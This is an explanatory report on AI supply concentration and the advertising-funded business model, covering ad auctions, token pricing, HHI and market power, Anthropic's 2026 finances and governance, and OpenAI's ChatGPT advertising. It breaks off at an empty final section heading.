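# The concentration of AI supply to businesses and the future of advertising-funded technology firms

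## How advertising and business AI sales make money, and how concentration is measured

Most everyday internet services, such as search engines, social networks and video sites, are free to use. The firms that run them earn their money from advertisers, and in the 2000s and 2010s this made a few of them among the most valuable companies in the world. In the 2020s another source of income has grown alongside advertising, as businesses pay to use large language models, AI systems that read and write text and computer code. Many of these systems work as agents, carrying out tasks over many steps with tools such as a browser or a code editor. A few firms sell most of the advanced AI that businesses buy, and those firms depend on a few suppliers of chips and data centres.

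A firm can sell more advertising every year while advertising shrinks as a share of its income, so a falling share does not by itself show that advertising is on its way out as a means of funding technology. Similarly, when only four firms sell AI, they may or may not be able to charge what they like. Both questions depend largely on how each business makes money.

### Free to users, sold to advertisers

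Economists treat a search engine or a social network as a two-sided market, meaning a platform that must attract two groups of customers, each of which comes partly because of the other. Rochet and Tirole (2003), in *Platform Competition in Two-Sided Markets*, observed that such platforms often treat one group as a loss leader and make their profit on the other. Newspapers and free television channels, for example, subsidise readers and viewers and charge advertisers. According to Evans and Schmalensee (2007), a profit-maximising platform may charge one side less than cost even in the long run, and some platforms charge negative prices.

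In *Two-Sided Markets*, Rochet and Tirole (2005) consider a platform that charges the buyer aB and the seller aS for each interaction, so that the total is a = aB + aS. They define the market as one-sided if the number of interactions depends only on the total, and two-sided if the number changes when the platform shifts part of the charge from one side to the other and keeps the total constant. Value-added tax is a one-sided case because the price adjusts and sales stay the same whether the shop or the customer hands over the tax. Search is two-sided. If a search engine charged the advertiser ten cents less for each visit and charged the user ten cents instead, many users would search less, and the advertiser has no practical way to refund them. Charging users nothing is therefore a commercial choice with large effects.

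The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), Britain's competition regulator, pointed out in its *Statement of Scope* for a study of online platforms that users of "free" services give their attention and data in exchange. They may also pay money indirectly, since advertisers recover their costs in the prices of what they sell.

The CMA's *Appendix Q*, from the same study (2020), breaks the revenue of a search engine into three factors:

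revenue = searches × ad clicks per search × price per click

A social network's advertising revenue depends on how much time users spend on it, how many ads it shows them in that time and the price per ad. In general, advertising revenue is roughly the number of users times the number of ads per user times the price per ad. For example, if 1,000 searches yield 20 clicks on ads at $2 each, the search engine earns $40, or four cents a search.

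That $2 price is set by auction, which is how search engines sell ad places. The platform weights each bid by the quality of the ad, chiefly its relevance to the search, and the next-best weighted bid largely determines what the winner pays. If advertiser A bids $2.50 with a quality weight of 0.8, and advertiser B bids $4 with a weight of 0.4, A's score is 2.0 and B's is 1.6, so A wins with the lower bid. A then pays the bid that would just have matched B's score, which is 1.6 ÷ 0.8 = $2.

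The platform still has a lot of influence over the result. When only one bid qualifies, the winner pays the reserve price, a minimum that the platform sets. The CMA found that advertisers on Google paid the reserve price about 50 to 70 per cent of the time, although these cases brought in only about 10 to 30 per cent of revenue. The platform also decides how many ads to show. Showing more can raise one factor in the formula but lower another, because too many ads drive users elsewhere or lead them to ignore ads, as Google's own experiments confirmed. If extra ads raised clicks from 20 to 30 per thousand searches but users then searched 40 per cent less, the $40 would fall to $36.

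An advertiser can afford to bid up to the profit it expects from a click. Advertiser A bid $2.50 because one click in 40 leads to a sale with $100 of profit. If the same people then have less to spend, only one click in 80 might lead to a sale. If both advertisers halve their bids in response, the price falls to $1 and the thousand searches earn $20, even though the audience is the same size. Advertising income therefore depends on the audience's purchasing power as well as its size.

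### Selling AI by the token

Developers of AI models charge for much of their business use by the token, a unit of text that is often shorter than a word. They usually charge more per token for text that a model writes than for text it reads. Under this usage-based pricing, a customer's bill rises and falls with the amount of use. Some customers instead pay a fixed subscription per employee, so the developer bears the risk of unusually heavy use.

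Agents use many tokens, and they read far more than they write because at each step the model rereads the instructions, the files and the results of earlier steps. For example, an agent that reads 10 million tokens at $4 per million and writes 1 million at $20 per million would earn the developer $40 + $20 = $60, as much as 1,500 of the searches above. These figures are revenues, before any costs are subtracted. Most of a search engine's costs are fixed in the short term, as the CMA noted, whereas every additional token requires more computing. If the developer spends $35 on computing for this task, it keeps $25 of the $60, and it must still recover the cost of training the model.

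The price a business will pay for an AI agent's work depends on the value of that work. A customer who would otherwise pay a programmer $300 has good reason to pay $60 for the same result. If the agent succeeds only half the time, each success costs an average of $120, plus the cost of checking the work, so the saving is smaller. If a rival's model does the job equally well for $45, that price limits what the supplier can charge, and the $300 hardly matters. Unlike advertising, these sales don't require an audience. The agent can work overnight unattended, and one large company can generate more revenue than millions of casual users. The public's purchasing power still matters indirectly when the customer sells to consumers, but its buyers may instead be other businesses or governments.

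Nor does all the money stay with the developer of the model. AI supply has four main layers:

- chips, the specialised processors that carry out the calculations;
- data centres, which house the chips and supply power, cooling and network connections, and many of which belong to hyperscalers, the companies that rent out computing on a very large scale;
- models, which developers train and then sell access to;
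- applications, the finished products that other firms build on a model, such as a coding assistant or a customer-service system.

Suppose an application company charges its client $90 for a finished task. It pays the model developer $60, the developer pays a data-centre operator $35, and the operator pays a chipmaker $15. The four firms together report $200 of revenue, though the client spent only $90. Adding up revenues across the layers counts the same dollars several times, so a quoted total for "AI revenue" may exceed what clients spent.

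Some layers of AI supply may be more competitive than others. Hundreds of applications might rely on the same three models, or a dozen models might run on one company's chips. Some firms own several layers (vertical integration) and can sell cheaply in one while earning a profit in another. Some developers publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. A business that uses one can avoid paying a model developer, but it still needs chips and a data centre.

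### Concentration, market power and economic power

Concentration is the degree to which a few firms hold most of a market. Its most common measure is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI). As the Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* (2024) explains, one squares each firm's percentage share and adds the results:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

With shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent, the index is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. Four equal firms would give a lower figure, 2,500, because squaring gives more weight to larger shares. A monopoly gives 10,000, and a market of many tiny firms comes close to zero.

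The US Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission (FTC) call a market highly concentrated when its index exceeds 1,800. Under *Guideline 1* of their 2023 merger guidelines, they presume that a merger harms competition if it raises the index by more than 100 points and leaves it above 1,800. The merging firms can rebut the presumption with evidence. A merger of firms with shares a and b adds 2ab to the index, so if the two smallest firms in the example merged, the index would rise by 2 × 20 × 10 = 400, to 3,400.

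Older articles often give the threshold as 2,500, which comes from the 2010 guidelines. Those guidelines also required a rise of more than 200 points (Congressional Research Service, 2024). Both agencies kept the stricter 2023 version in February 2025, though many observers had expected the Trump administration to drop it, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *Here to Stay?* (2025). The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, argued in a memo that the agencies should value stability. The 2023 guidelines were still shaping merger review in July 2026, according to Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers. The agencies use the threshold to screen mergers, and a market can be far above it without anyone having broken the law.

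A larger difficulty is that every share depends on how the market is defined. *The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* (Snyder, 2024) cites Jeff Bezos, who as head of Amazon told Congress in 2020 that the company had less than 1 per cent of the $25 trillion worldwide retail market. Its share of online shopping in the United States was far larger. For an AI example, take the four sellers above and suppose that their customers would just as readily run open-weight models on their own machines, and already do so on a scale equal to the four sellers' combined sales. Counting that use halves each seller's share, to 20, 15, 10 and 5 per cent, and the index falls from 3,000 to about 750, although only the market definition has changed. The Department of Justice's *1982 Merger Guidelines* (1982) offer a sensible test: a group of products forms a market if a single seller of all of them could profitably raise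 the price.

Market power is something else again. It is the ability to keep prices above cost, or terms worse than competition would allow, without losing too many customers. Economists often express it with the Lerner formula:

(p − c) / p = 1 / η

Here p is the price a profit-maximising seller chooses, c is the cost of one more unit, and η is the percentage of sales the seller loses when it raises its price by 1 per cent. Rochet and Tirole showed that the total price a monopoly platform charges its two sides follows the same rule.

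Suppose two AI developers each have half the market, which makes the index 5,000. Their models are equally good, customers hold accounts with both (multi-homing), and moving work from one to the other takes an afternoon. If processing a million tokens costs $3 and η is 10, the price will be about $3.33. Now suppose ten suppliers each have a tenth of the market, which makes the index only 1,000, but their products are so integrated with customers' records and software that leaving would take months of work. With the same cost and an η of 2, the price is $6. Suppliers in the less concentrated market have much more market power because their customers face high switching costs.

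Concentration still matters, because two sellers who watch each other closely may learn not to undercut each other. This is the usual worry about an oligopoly, and it would undo the good result in the first case. Concentration is a reason to look for market power, which means examining whether customers switch, whether new firms enter and how prices behave. Prices can also mislead, since a developer that charges more than the cost of one more token may only be recovering what it spent on training. They are even harder to interpret in advertising, because a platform whose advertisers have few alternatives receives higher bids without having to raise any price itself. The CMA found that Google's search ads cost 30 to 40 per cent more than those on Bing, Microsoft's search engine. It considered this consistent with Google exploiting market power, but also with advantages of data or scale.

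Economic power is broader than either. It is a firm's capacity to affect many other firms and people because they depend on what it supplies. A data-centre company that charges barely more than cost has little market power, but if half of a country's banks run on its machines, a change in its terms or a long outage would affect nearly everyone. British law makes a similar distinction. In its *Strategic market status investigation into Google's general search services* (2025), the CMA had to establish that Google had substantial and entrenched market power, so it examined barriers to rivals as well as market shares. It separately had to show that Google held a position of "strategic significance", and it based that finding on the company's scale and the very large number of firms that rely on it.

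### Falling revenue, falling shares and run rates

Claims that AI sales are eroding the advertising-funded model can mean two things. Absolute erosion is a fall in the amount of money earned from advertising. Relative erosion is a fall in advertising's share of total revenue. Take a firm that starts with $80 from advertising and $20 from everything else:

- Relative erosion only: advertising rises to $100 and other revenue to $100, so advertising's share drops from 80 to 50 per cent.
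- Absolute erosion: advertising falls to $60 and other revenue stays at $20, so advertising's share drops from 80 to 75 per cent.

Advertising's share of revenue is not enough to tell whether the advertising business is in trouble. The share fell more at the firm whose advertising business is thriving. If other revenue had fallen to $10 in the second case, advertising's share would have risen to 86 per cent even as advertising revenue fell by a quarter.

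Advertising firms and AI developers are also hard to compare because young, fast-growing companies tend to quote an annualised run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to twelve months, often a single month's revenue multiplied by twelve. Suppose a developer earns $10 million in January and $10 million more in each following month, until it reaches $120 million in December. Its run rate in December is $1.44 billion, but it earned $780 million over the year. Comparing that run rate with another firm's annual revenue would overstate the developer's size by about 85 per cent, and faster growth would widen the gap. Under usage-based pricing, the run rate is not a secure forecast either, because customers without a minimum commitment can cut their use the following month.

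## Anthropic: an AI developer paid mainly by businesses

Sacra, a research firm that covers technology companies, estimates in its profile *Anthropic* that the developer of the Claude models had an annualised revenue run rate of about $80 billion at the end of October 2026. Anthropic earned $33.2 billion in the first nine months of that year, more than seven times its revenue for all of 2025.

Former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic in 2021. It has promised to keep Claude free of advertisements, and MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration* noted the company's focus on other sources of revenue. Anthropic's sales therefore add to relative erosion across the industry, but they are not evidence of absolute erosion.

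Most of what outsiders know about Anthropic's finances comes from its prospectus, the document a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public. Anthropic filed the first version on 26 October 2026 and added third-quarter results on 2 November. Financer's *Anthropic IPO* reports that the company sold its shares at $83 each and that they began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November. As of early December, its latest accounts ran to September.

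### Revenue, costs and the third-quarter loss

The table combines figures from Sacra and from *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). The first-quarter loss and the computing costs for the first two quarters are calculated from those figures.

| 2026, $ billion | January–March | April–June | July–September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4.7 | 11.6 | 17.0 |
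| Computing and infrastructure | 3.4 | 5.6 | 9.9 |
| Operating profit or loss | −1.7 | 1.0 | −0.6 |

Anthropic attributed its third-quarter operating loss of $567 million primarily to $5.0 billion of computing bought under short-term commitments, which cost significantly more than its multi-year contracts, and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a programme that matches donations. Without the donation charges, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. The computing bill matters more for the future because Anthropic will keep paying high short-term rates for as long as customer demand exceeds what its long-term contracts can supply. Revenue per dollar of computing fell from $2.08 to $1.72 in one quarter.

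Anthropic also reports an adjusted operating profit, which leaves out employees' pay in shares and the charitable charges. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported that this profit fell from 19 to 15 per cent of revenue, although it rose slightly in dollars. Of the quarter's $23.3 billion net loss, $21.9 billion reflects changes in the value of convertible notes and similar instruments. Convertible notes are debts that investors can exchange for shares. When the shares become more valuable, the company records a larger liability but pays out no cash. Anthropic's operations brought in $6.6 billion of cash over the nine months.

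Anthropic spends much less on running its models for customers than those customers pay. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) puts the cost of serving tokens in the first half of the year at $2.4 billion, or about 15 cents per dollar of the company's $16.3 billion revenue. But total spending on computing and infrastructure in the same months was about $8.9 billion, and much of the rest went on developing models. *Anthropic expects a second adjusted profit as its IPO nears* (Dina, 2026) also notes that Anthropic's 80 per cent margin leaves out the cost of training. A developer that stopped training would look very profitable for a while, but would then probably lose customers to better models.

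Demand seems to depend on keeping up with rivals' models. In June MediaPost reported that Anthropic's run rate was doubling roughly every six weeks. From July to October, by Sacra's figures, it rose by only 23 per cent, from $65 billion to $80 billion. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, partly blamed the slowdown on a period when Anthropic's models compared less well with its rivals', and expected growth to pick up again in the fourth quarter.

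### Who the customers are

About 79 per cent of nine-month revenue, or $26.3 billion, was usage-based, and the other 21 per cent, or $6.9 billion, came from subscriptions. The usage-based share may be close to the share that comes from businesses, but the two are not necessarily the same. Kahn described the usage-based revenue of the first half as coming from enterprise customers, and City AM's *Anthropic files for IPO as race with OpenAI heats up* put the share from business products at around 80 per cent.

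However, the accounts divide revenue by how customers pay, which does not fully separate businesses from individuals. A small company that buys a Team plan pays a subscription of $20 to $125 per employee per month. An individual who exceeds the limits of a personal plan can pay for extra usage. Larger companies often pay both ways, since the self-service enterprise plan starts at $20 per seat per month and charges separately for tokens. A company with 1,000 seats whose staff use $80,000 of tokens in a month would pay that amount for usage and another $20,000 in seat fees. The business share of revenue could therefore be somewhat above or below 79 per cent.

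Account sizes give a better idea of how much revenue comes from businesses. In the twelve months to September, more than 11,900 customers spent at least $100,000 each. They spent about $2.2 million each on average and together supplied $26.1 billion, or 74 per cent of revenue. The remaining 26 per cent came from about 40 million smaller customers, who spent an average of about $230 each. Few individuals spend $100,000 a year on AI, so organisations almost certainly supply at least around three-quarters of revenue, and many of the smaller accounts must be businesses too.

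The five largest customers provided about 25 per cent of revenue over the nine months, and none provided more than 10 per cent. According to earlier press reports, two customers together provided a quarter. That may have been true when Anthropic was smaller, but it cannot have been true of these nine months, when no two customers provided more than 20 per cent. Anthropic also appears to be becoming less dependent on its largest customers. The top five provided 21 per cent of revenue in the third quarter and, if they were the same five throughout, about 29 per cent in the first half.

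These five still spent an average of $1.7 billion each in nine months, so losing one would hurt Anthropic. The evidence so far is that customers are spending more. Anthropic reported net revenue retention of about 900 per cent, meaning that customers who were already buying a year earlier now spend roughly nine times as much.

### Fixed costs and cancellable sales

Anthropic must secure its computing years before it knows how much customers will buy. In the amended prospectus, its purchase commitments and leases, including some signed after the end of September, came to about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. It expects to incur about half, $447.5 billion, before 2031 and almost all of the rest by 2045. It must pay $69.8 billion in the twelve months after September 2026. As Kahn pointed out, Anthropic owes much of this money no matter how little computing its customers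 use.

Anthropic's customers have committed to far less, and many can reduce their usage or end their contracts with limited or no notice. At the end of September, Anthropic had $13.8 billion in contracted revenue that it had not yet recorded, equal to about eleven weeks of sales at the third-quarter rate. Its computing payments due within a year are five times that amount.

Anthropic's $13.8 billion of contracted revenue is not directly comparable with its full $895.4 billion of commitments, because the commitments run for almost two decades and most of its sales never appear as contracted revenue, since customers pay as they go. A fairer test is whether Anthropic could meet its commitments if sales stopped growing. Four quarters of revenue at the third-quarter level would total $68 billion, slightly less than the $69.8 billion due for computing in the first year, leaving nothing for salaries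 or other expenses. After that year, the commitments before 2031 average about $116 billion a year. This explains the statement in the prospectus, quoted by Kahn, that "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly".

The growth required is not unusual by Anthropic's recent standards. Two more quarters of 47 per cent growth would bring annualised revenue to about $146 billion. At the end of September, before the share sale, Anthropic also had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, so one bad year would not ruin it. The serious danger is a lasting slowdown while new capacity keeps arriving, and Anthropic expects its growth rate to decline.

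The damage from a slowdown depends on how much of the computing bill Anthropic can cut. If customers had used a fifth less in the third quarter, revenue would have been $3.4 billion lower. The operating loss would have been about $2 billion if the computing bill had also shrunk by a fifth, and about $4 billion if Anthropic had owed the whole bill regardless. Short-term computing contracts give Anthropic some protection because it can let them lapse, but they are expensive and reduced its third-quarter margin. Anthropic plans to replace them with cheaper long-term capacity, partly through Anthropic Direct, its own dedicated infrastructure. This will lower the cost of each token, but Anthropic will owe a larger share of its computing bill even if usage falls.

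Fixed costs of this kind weaken a seller's bargaining position when it has spare capacity. If a customer offers $5 million for work that would use $9 million worth of computing, a developer that buys computing as needed would refuse, but one that owes the $9 million anyway is $5 million better off accepting. A large buyer who knows this can hold out for a discount. Anthropic already gives up some revenue for certainty. According to Kahn, it offers lower token prices to enterprise customers who sign non-cancellable, multi-year contracts with a minimum spend.

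In the third quarter, however, Anthropic was short of computing capacity, which put it in a stronger position. The Information's *How Anthropic and OpenAI Are Fighting for Enterprise Spending* reported that the company took a hard line on discounts once customers had used up the tokens they had bought. The article described this as an opening for OpenAI, which was more flexible. Lower prices on new models and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, or about 3 per cent of what it would otherwise have earned.

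Some buyers are also trying to spend less. Meta and Microsoft want to reduce their employees' use of Claude, according to *Meta and Microsoft want to stop their employees using Claude* (Hale, 2026). In August, *Anthropic Customers Switch to Cheaper Models Ahead of IPO* (PYMNTS, 2026) relayed reports that customers were choosing cheaper alternatives to Anthropic's most powerful model. Customers can switch to a cheaper Claude model without leaving Anthropic. At the prices Sacra lists, an agent that reads 10 million tokens and writes 1 million costs $150 on Fable 5.1, $60 on Opus 5.5 and $30 on Sonnet 5.5. Anthropic can therefore keep a customer but lose most of the revenue, unless the lower price leads the customer to use Claude more.

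### Spellbook and Claude for Legal

Some of Anthropic's customers build their own products on Claude, and Anthropic has begun to sell products that compete with them. Spellbook, a company in Toronto, makes software that drafts and reviews contracts inside Microsoft Word. Sacra's *Spellbook* puts the company's 2026 revenue at $80 million and lists models from OpenAI and Anthropic among its costs. According to Anthropic's *Spellbook runs 530,000 contract reviews a month with Claude*, a promotional case study, Spellbook experimented early on with adapting its own model, gave up, and came to rely mostly on Claude. Spellbook's chief executive, Scott Stevenson, said most of the value the company adds is in the software around the models.

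Anthropic now offers some of that software too. Fortune (2026) reported that in May 2026 it released 12 legal plugins, which adapt Claude to particular kinds of legal work, and more than 20 integrations with tools that law firms already use. One plugin covers commercial law, and Claude also works inside Word. Every paying Claude customer can use the plugins, according to ComplexDiscovery. Anthropic added more legal tools in October (*Introducing artifacts for legal work with Claude*, 2026).

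A supplier in this position has a cost advantage. If reviewing a contract takes $1 of tokens, Spellbook pays Anthropic $1, but running the model costs Anthropic about 15 cents, at its average for the first half of the year. Anthropic can give its legal software away and profit from the tokens, whereas Spellbook has to charge enough to cover both the software and the tokens. Pajkovic (2026), in *Claude for Lawyers*, a comparison on Spellbook's website, accordingly concedes that Claude for Legal is free and stresses features Claude lacks, such as checking a contract's terms against market data.

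According to Sacra's profile of Anthropic, Forbes reported in November that Spellbook had moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Claude for Legal entered its market. Spellbook could do this because it already had a second supplier. Anthropic therefore had little power to keep this customer, which could evidently switch without too much difficulty even though it had tuned about 15 agent configurations for contract review alone. Other application companies have reduced their dependence by building on open-weight models, as the coding company Cursor did with a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot.

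A customer this small, however, can do little to deter Anthropic by threatening to leave. Spellbook's annual revenue is less than half of what Anthropic takes in on an average day. Anthropic could lose hundreds of such customers and still make a net gain if enough of their clients switched to its own tools. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Vertical Software Rollout Threatens Enterprise AI Builders* (2026) describes the same competitive threat to other companies that build on Anthropic's models.

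It is less clear how much Claude for Legal has harmed Spellbook. Sacra's *AI Headlines Lifted Spellbook Demos* reports that demonstrations to lawyers rose from about 200 a week in December to 450 after news coverage of Claude's legal tools, and concludes that general-purpose AI is expanding the market for specialist software. This evidence is weak because Spellbook doubled its sales capacity in the first quarter of 2026 and was giving 400 demonstrations a week by the end of that quarter, before the May launch. Demonstrations may also not lead to sales, and some of those lawyers may have been comparing Spellbook with a free alternative.

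### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and its stated public purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI. The share structure in its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) divides control between two places.

Anthropic's seven co-founders jointly hold one special share that carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on matters put to stockholders generally. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company, has the general authority to elect and remove a majority of the board. The founders' votes decide the remaining board seats. Public shareholders get one vote per share, but they could not outvote the founders even if they all voted together. The company's strategic business partners mainly hold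 non-voting shares, so suppliers that have invested in Anthropic cannot use those shares to steer it.

The main argument for this arrangement is that investors cannot force the company to put profit first. If the board delayed a model for safety reasons and the share price fell, shareholders could not vote out the directors the Trust had chosen. Those directors answer to people who gain nothing from a higher share price. The division of power also gives the founders some reason to persuade the Trust rather than overrule it.

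But Mowshowitz reads the first filing as letting the founders overrule the Trust if the employees side with them. He expects the founders to largely run Anthropic indefinitely, with the Trust taking over only once enough of them have left. He also considers the Trust a respectable governance body but not one focused on AI safety, although Anthropic lists AI safety among the trustees' fields of expertise. If he is right about the voting rules, the Trust protects the founders from investors but is a less reliable check on the founders themselves.

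The arrangement is an even weaker check on economic power. Spellbook and the other businesses that depend on Claude have no vote in it. The trustees can choose directors who care about fair dealing, but the share structure does not limit what Anthropic charges or which of its customers' markets it enters. Competition from other developers and competition law offer more protection on both points.

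Directors whom investors cannot remove also face financial pressure. Anthropic estimated that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms accounted for 5 to 7 per cent of nine-month revenue, or roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, so strictly enforcing its rules would be expensive. The directors may soon face a harder decision. Rijo quotes a warning in the amended prospectus that Anthropic "may imminently meet" its own definition of AI dramatically accelerating progress, which would trigger extra safety rules. If those rules delayed a new model, Anthropic would still have to pay the $69.8 billion for computing.

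## OpenAI: business sales and advertising in one company

OpenAI sells AI to businesses, as Anthropic does, but it also runs the chatbot ChatGPT, one of the most widely used consumer services in the world. About 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT every week, and about 100 million of them pay for a subscription, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI冲刺IPO* (2026), a Chinese report based on Bloomberg's coverage. In 2026, businesses overtook consumers as OpenAI's main source of revenue, which made the company less dependent on a mass audience. But it also began to show advertisements in ChatGPT that year, which gave it a new reason to want a large number of users.

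### The move to business customers

At the start of 2026, consumers supplied about 60 per cent of OpenAI's revenue and businesses about 40 per cent. On 14 August the chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told shareholders that business revenue had overtaken consumer revenue, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI CFO tells shareholders enterprise revenue has overtaken ChatGPT*. She had not expected the two to be equal until the end of the year.

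Consumer revenue was growing quickly too. It rose 20 per cent from June to July, while business revenue rose 32 per cent, according to 凤凰网's *7月环比增32%* (2026), which relayed a CNBC report. Consumers' share of revenue therefore fell even though OpenAI was earning more from them. At those rates, business sales would have gone from 48 per cent of revenue in June to just over half in July.

Growth then stopped, at least for a while. OpenAI's total run rate rose from about $40 billion in August to about $50 billion around the end of September, and was still about $50 billion at the end of November. That was about 20 per cent below the company's target, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI responded that its business run rate had doubled in the third quarter, which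 is consistent with the report because the plateau came after that quarter ended in September. The Journal's sources partly blamed a poor reception for GPT-6.2, OpenAI's newest model. If they are right, OpenAI's sales, like Anthropic's, depend on keeping up with rivals' models.

OpenAI's losses are much larger than Anthropic's. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, put OpenAI's operating loss at $13.5 billion in the latest quarter, against Anthropic's $0.6 billion from July to September. OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026, more than the roughly $35 billion of revenue it has projected for the year. One of Forlini's sources said OpenAI has $130 billion on its balance sheet, enough for almost three years at that pace. But it is struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round, so it can't count on investors to cover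 losses of this size indefinitely.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenues are harder to compare than their losses because the companies account for some sales differently. If a cloud company sells $100 of model use to a client and keeps $20, Anthropic would record $100 of revenue and a $20 expense. For certain sales through partners such as Microsoft, OpenAI records only its own share, which would be $80 here. As Sacra pointed out, this difference does not by itself make either company more profitable.

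### How the advertisements work

OpenAI started testing advertisements in the United States on 9 February 2026. They appear on the Free plan and on Go, which costs $8 a month in the US. The more expensive Plus and Pro plans have no advertisements, and neither do the business and education plans.

OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT* lists further exclusions. The company shows no advertisements to users it believes are under 18, judging their age partly from how they use the service. It keeps advertisements away from conversations about health, mental health and politics, and it accepts no political advertising. Free users can switch advertisements off, but they then get fewer messages and lose some tools, such as image generation.

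Advertisements in ChatGPT normally appear below the answer, with a label. A grocery company that wants to reach people planning meals, for example, would write "context hints", which describe the conversations where its products might be relevant, and set a maximum bid. OpenAI's system compares each conversation with the hints, the advertisement's text and the linked web page. It then runs a relevance-weighted, second-price auction, much like a search engine's, according to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT: The Basics*.

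Advertisers can pay for views or for clicks. They can also ask the system to look for likely buyers, though the standard version of this option still charges per click. OpenAI suggests a starting maximum of $3 to $5 a click. The default maximum for a thousand views is $60, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI opens ChatGPT ads manager to all US businesses with CPC bidding*. If 1.5 per cent of views lead to a click, $60 for a thousand views works out at $4 a click.

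People tell a chatbot much more than they type into a search box. Someone choosing a mattress might mention a bad back, a small bedroom and a budget of $400. These details could help an advertiser, so their use is sensitive. OpenAI always uses the current conversation to choose an advertisement. If personalisation is on, it may also use past chats, ChatGPT's stored memories of the user and the user's reactions to earlier advertisements. Users can turn personalisation off, and OpenAI did not initially offer it in the European Economic Area or Switzerland. Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* described a version in which OpenAI asks for consent first, so the default seems to vary by location.

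Advertisers receive only totals, such as the number of views and clicks, and OpenAI promises never to sell them users' data. But according to PPC Land's *OpenAI's privacy policy now lets advertisers send purchase data*, advertisers can also send OpenAI data about purchases, which can help it connect an advertisement with a later sale. The promise therefore limits what advertisers learn about users much more than it limits what OpenAI learns.

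A few weeks before the launch, OpenAI set out its advertising principles in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026). Under the heading "answer independence", it promised that advertisements would not influence answers and would always be separate and clearly labelled. It also said that it does not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT and puts users' trust ahead of revenue. According to its help page, advertisements run on separate systems from the chat model, and ChatGPT has no access to the advertisement on a user's screen unless the user chooses to share it and ask about it.

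### How much the advertisements earn

On 31 August OpenAI announced that advertising had reached a run rate of $1 billion in less than 200 days (OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026)). Ads were then available in over 40 countries. By October they were available in 83, and the number of advertisers had risen from 20,000 in late August to more than 100,000, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*. In early December Friar said the run rate had been $2 billion before the holiday season and $3 billion after Cyber Monday (30 November) (EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026)).

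All three figures are run rates, and the last is a seasonal peak. A $3 billion run rate means about $8 million a day. If the extra $1 billion lasted only through four weeks of holiday shopping, it would bring in about $77 million. Even at the peak rate, advertising revenue is small compared with the operating loss, which averaged about $147 million a day in the latest quarter.

OpenAI's advertising revenue of $3 billion is 6 per cent of its total run rate of about $50 billion, and the pre-holiday figure of $2 billion is 4 per cent. The share was about 2.5 per cent in August. Advertising at OpenAI is therefore growing both in dollars and as a share of revenue, while its share across the industry is falling, partly because of OpenAI's own business sales.

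Across 1.2 billion weekly users, $3 billion a year is $2.50 each. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, earned about $196 billion from advertising in 2025, or about $55 for each of the roughly 3.6 billion daily users it had at the end of that year. The comparison is rough because Meta counts daily users, who are more devoted than weekly ones, and because ChatGPT's advertisements were less than ten months old. Still, the differences in counting are far too small to explain a gap of more than twenty to one. If OpenAI earned as much per user as Meta, its present audience would bring in about $66 billion a year, more than its entire current run rate.

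It is hard to say how much of that gap OpenAI could close. At $4 a click, $2.50 per user a year is about five clicks for every eight users, which leaves a lot of room for growth. But people scroll through Instagram for long stretches with nothing particular in mind, so it can show them an advertisement at any point. Many ChatGPT conversations, by contrast, are about homework or computer code and involve no product to advertise, and others are on subjects where OpenAI doesn't allow advertisements.

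Much of the growth so far seems to have come from new, smaller advertisers. The annual run rate per advertiser fell from about $50,000 in late August to at most about $20,000 before the holidays. Smaller advertisers could join because OpenAI had opened a self-service system and dropped its $50,000 minimum spend (Digiday's *OpenAI opens up ChatGPT ads manager to the U.S.*). Many of them may be testing a new channel with a small budget.

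Days before the $1 billion announcement, advertising agencies that were early buyers complained on LinkedIn that they were not seeing results, according to MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026). OpenAI's announcement gave the example of an online shop whose sales were three times its advertising spending over 28 days. OpenAI chose this single case, and the advertisements may not have been profitable. If the shop keeps 30 cents of each dollar of sales after paying for the goods, each $1 of advertising brings in only 90 cents to cover it. OpenAI tells advertisers in its *Frequently asked questions* that it has no performance benchmarks yet.

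The agencies' complaints are anecdotal too, and they evidently did not stop tens of thousands of others from signing up. A better test would be how many advertisers come back after their first campaign. At $4 a click, a seller who makes $100 on each sale needs one click in 25 to end in a purchase to break even, and most sellers will know within a few months whether they are reaching that rate.

### The memo on revenue

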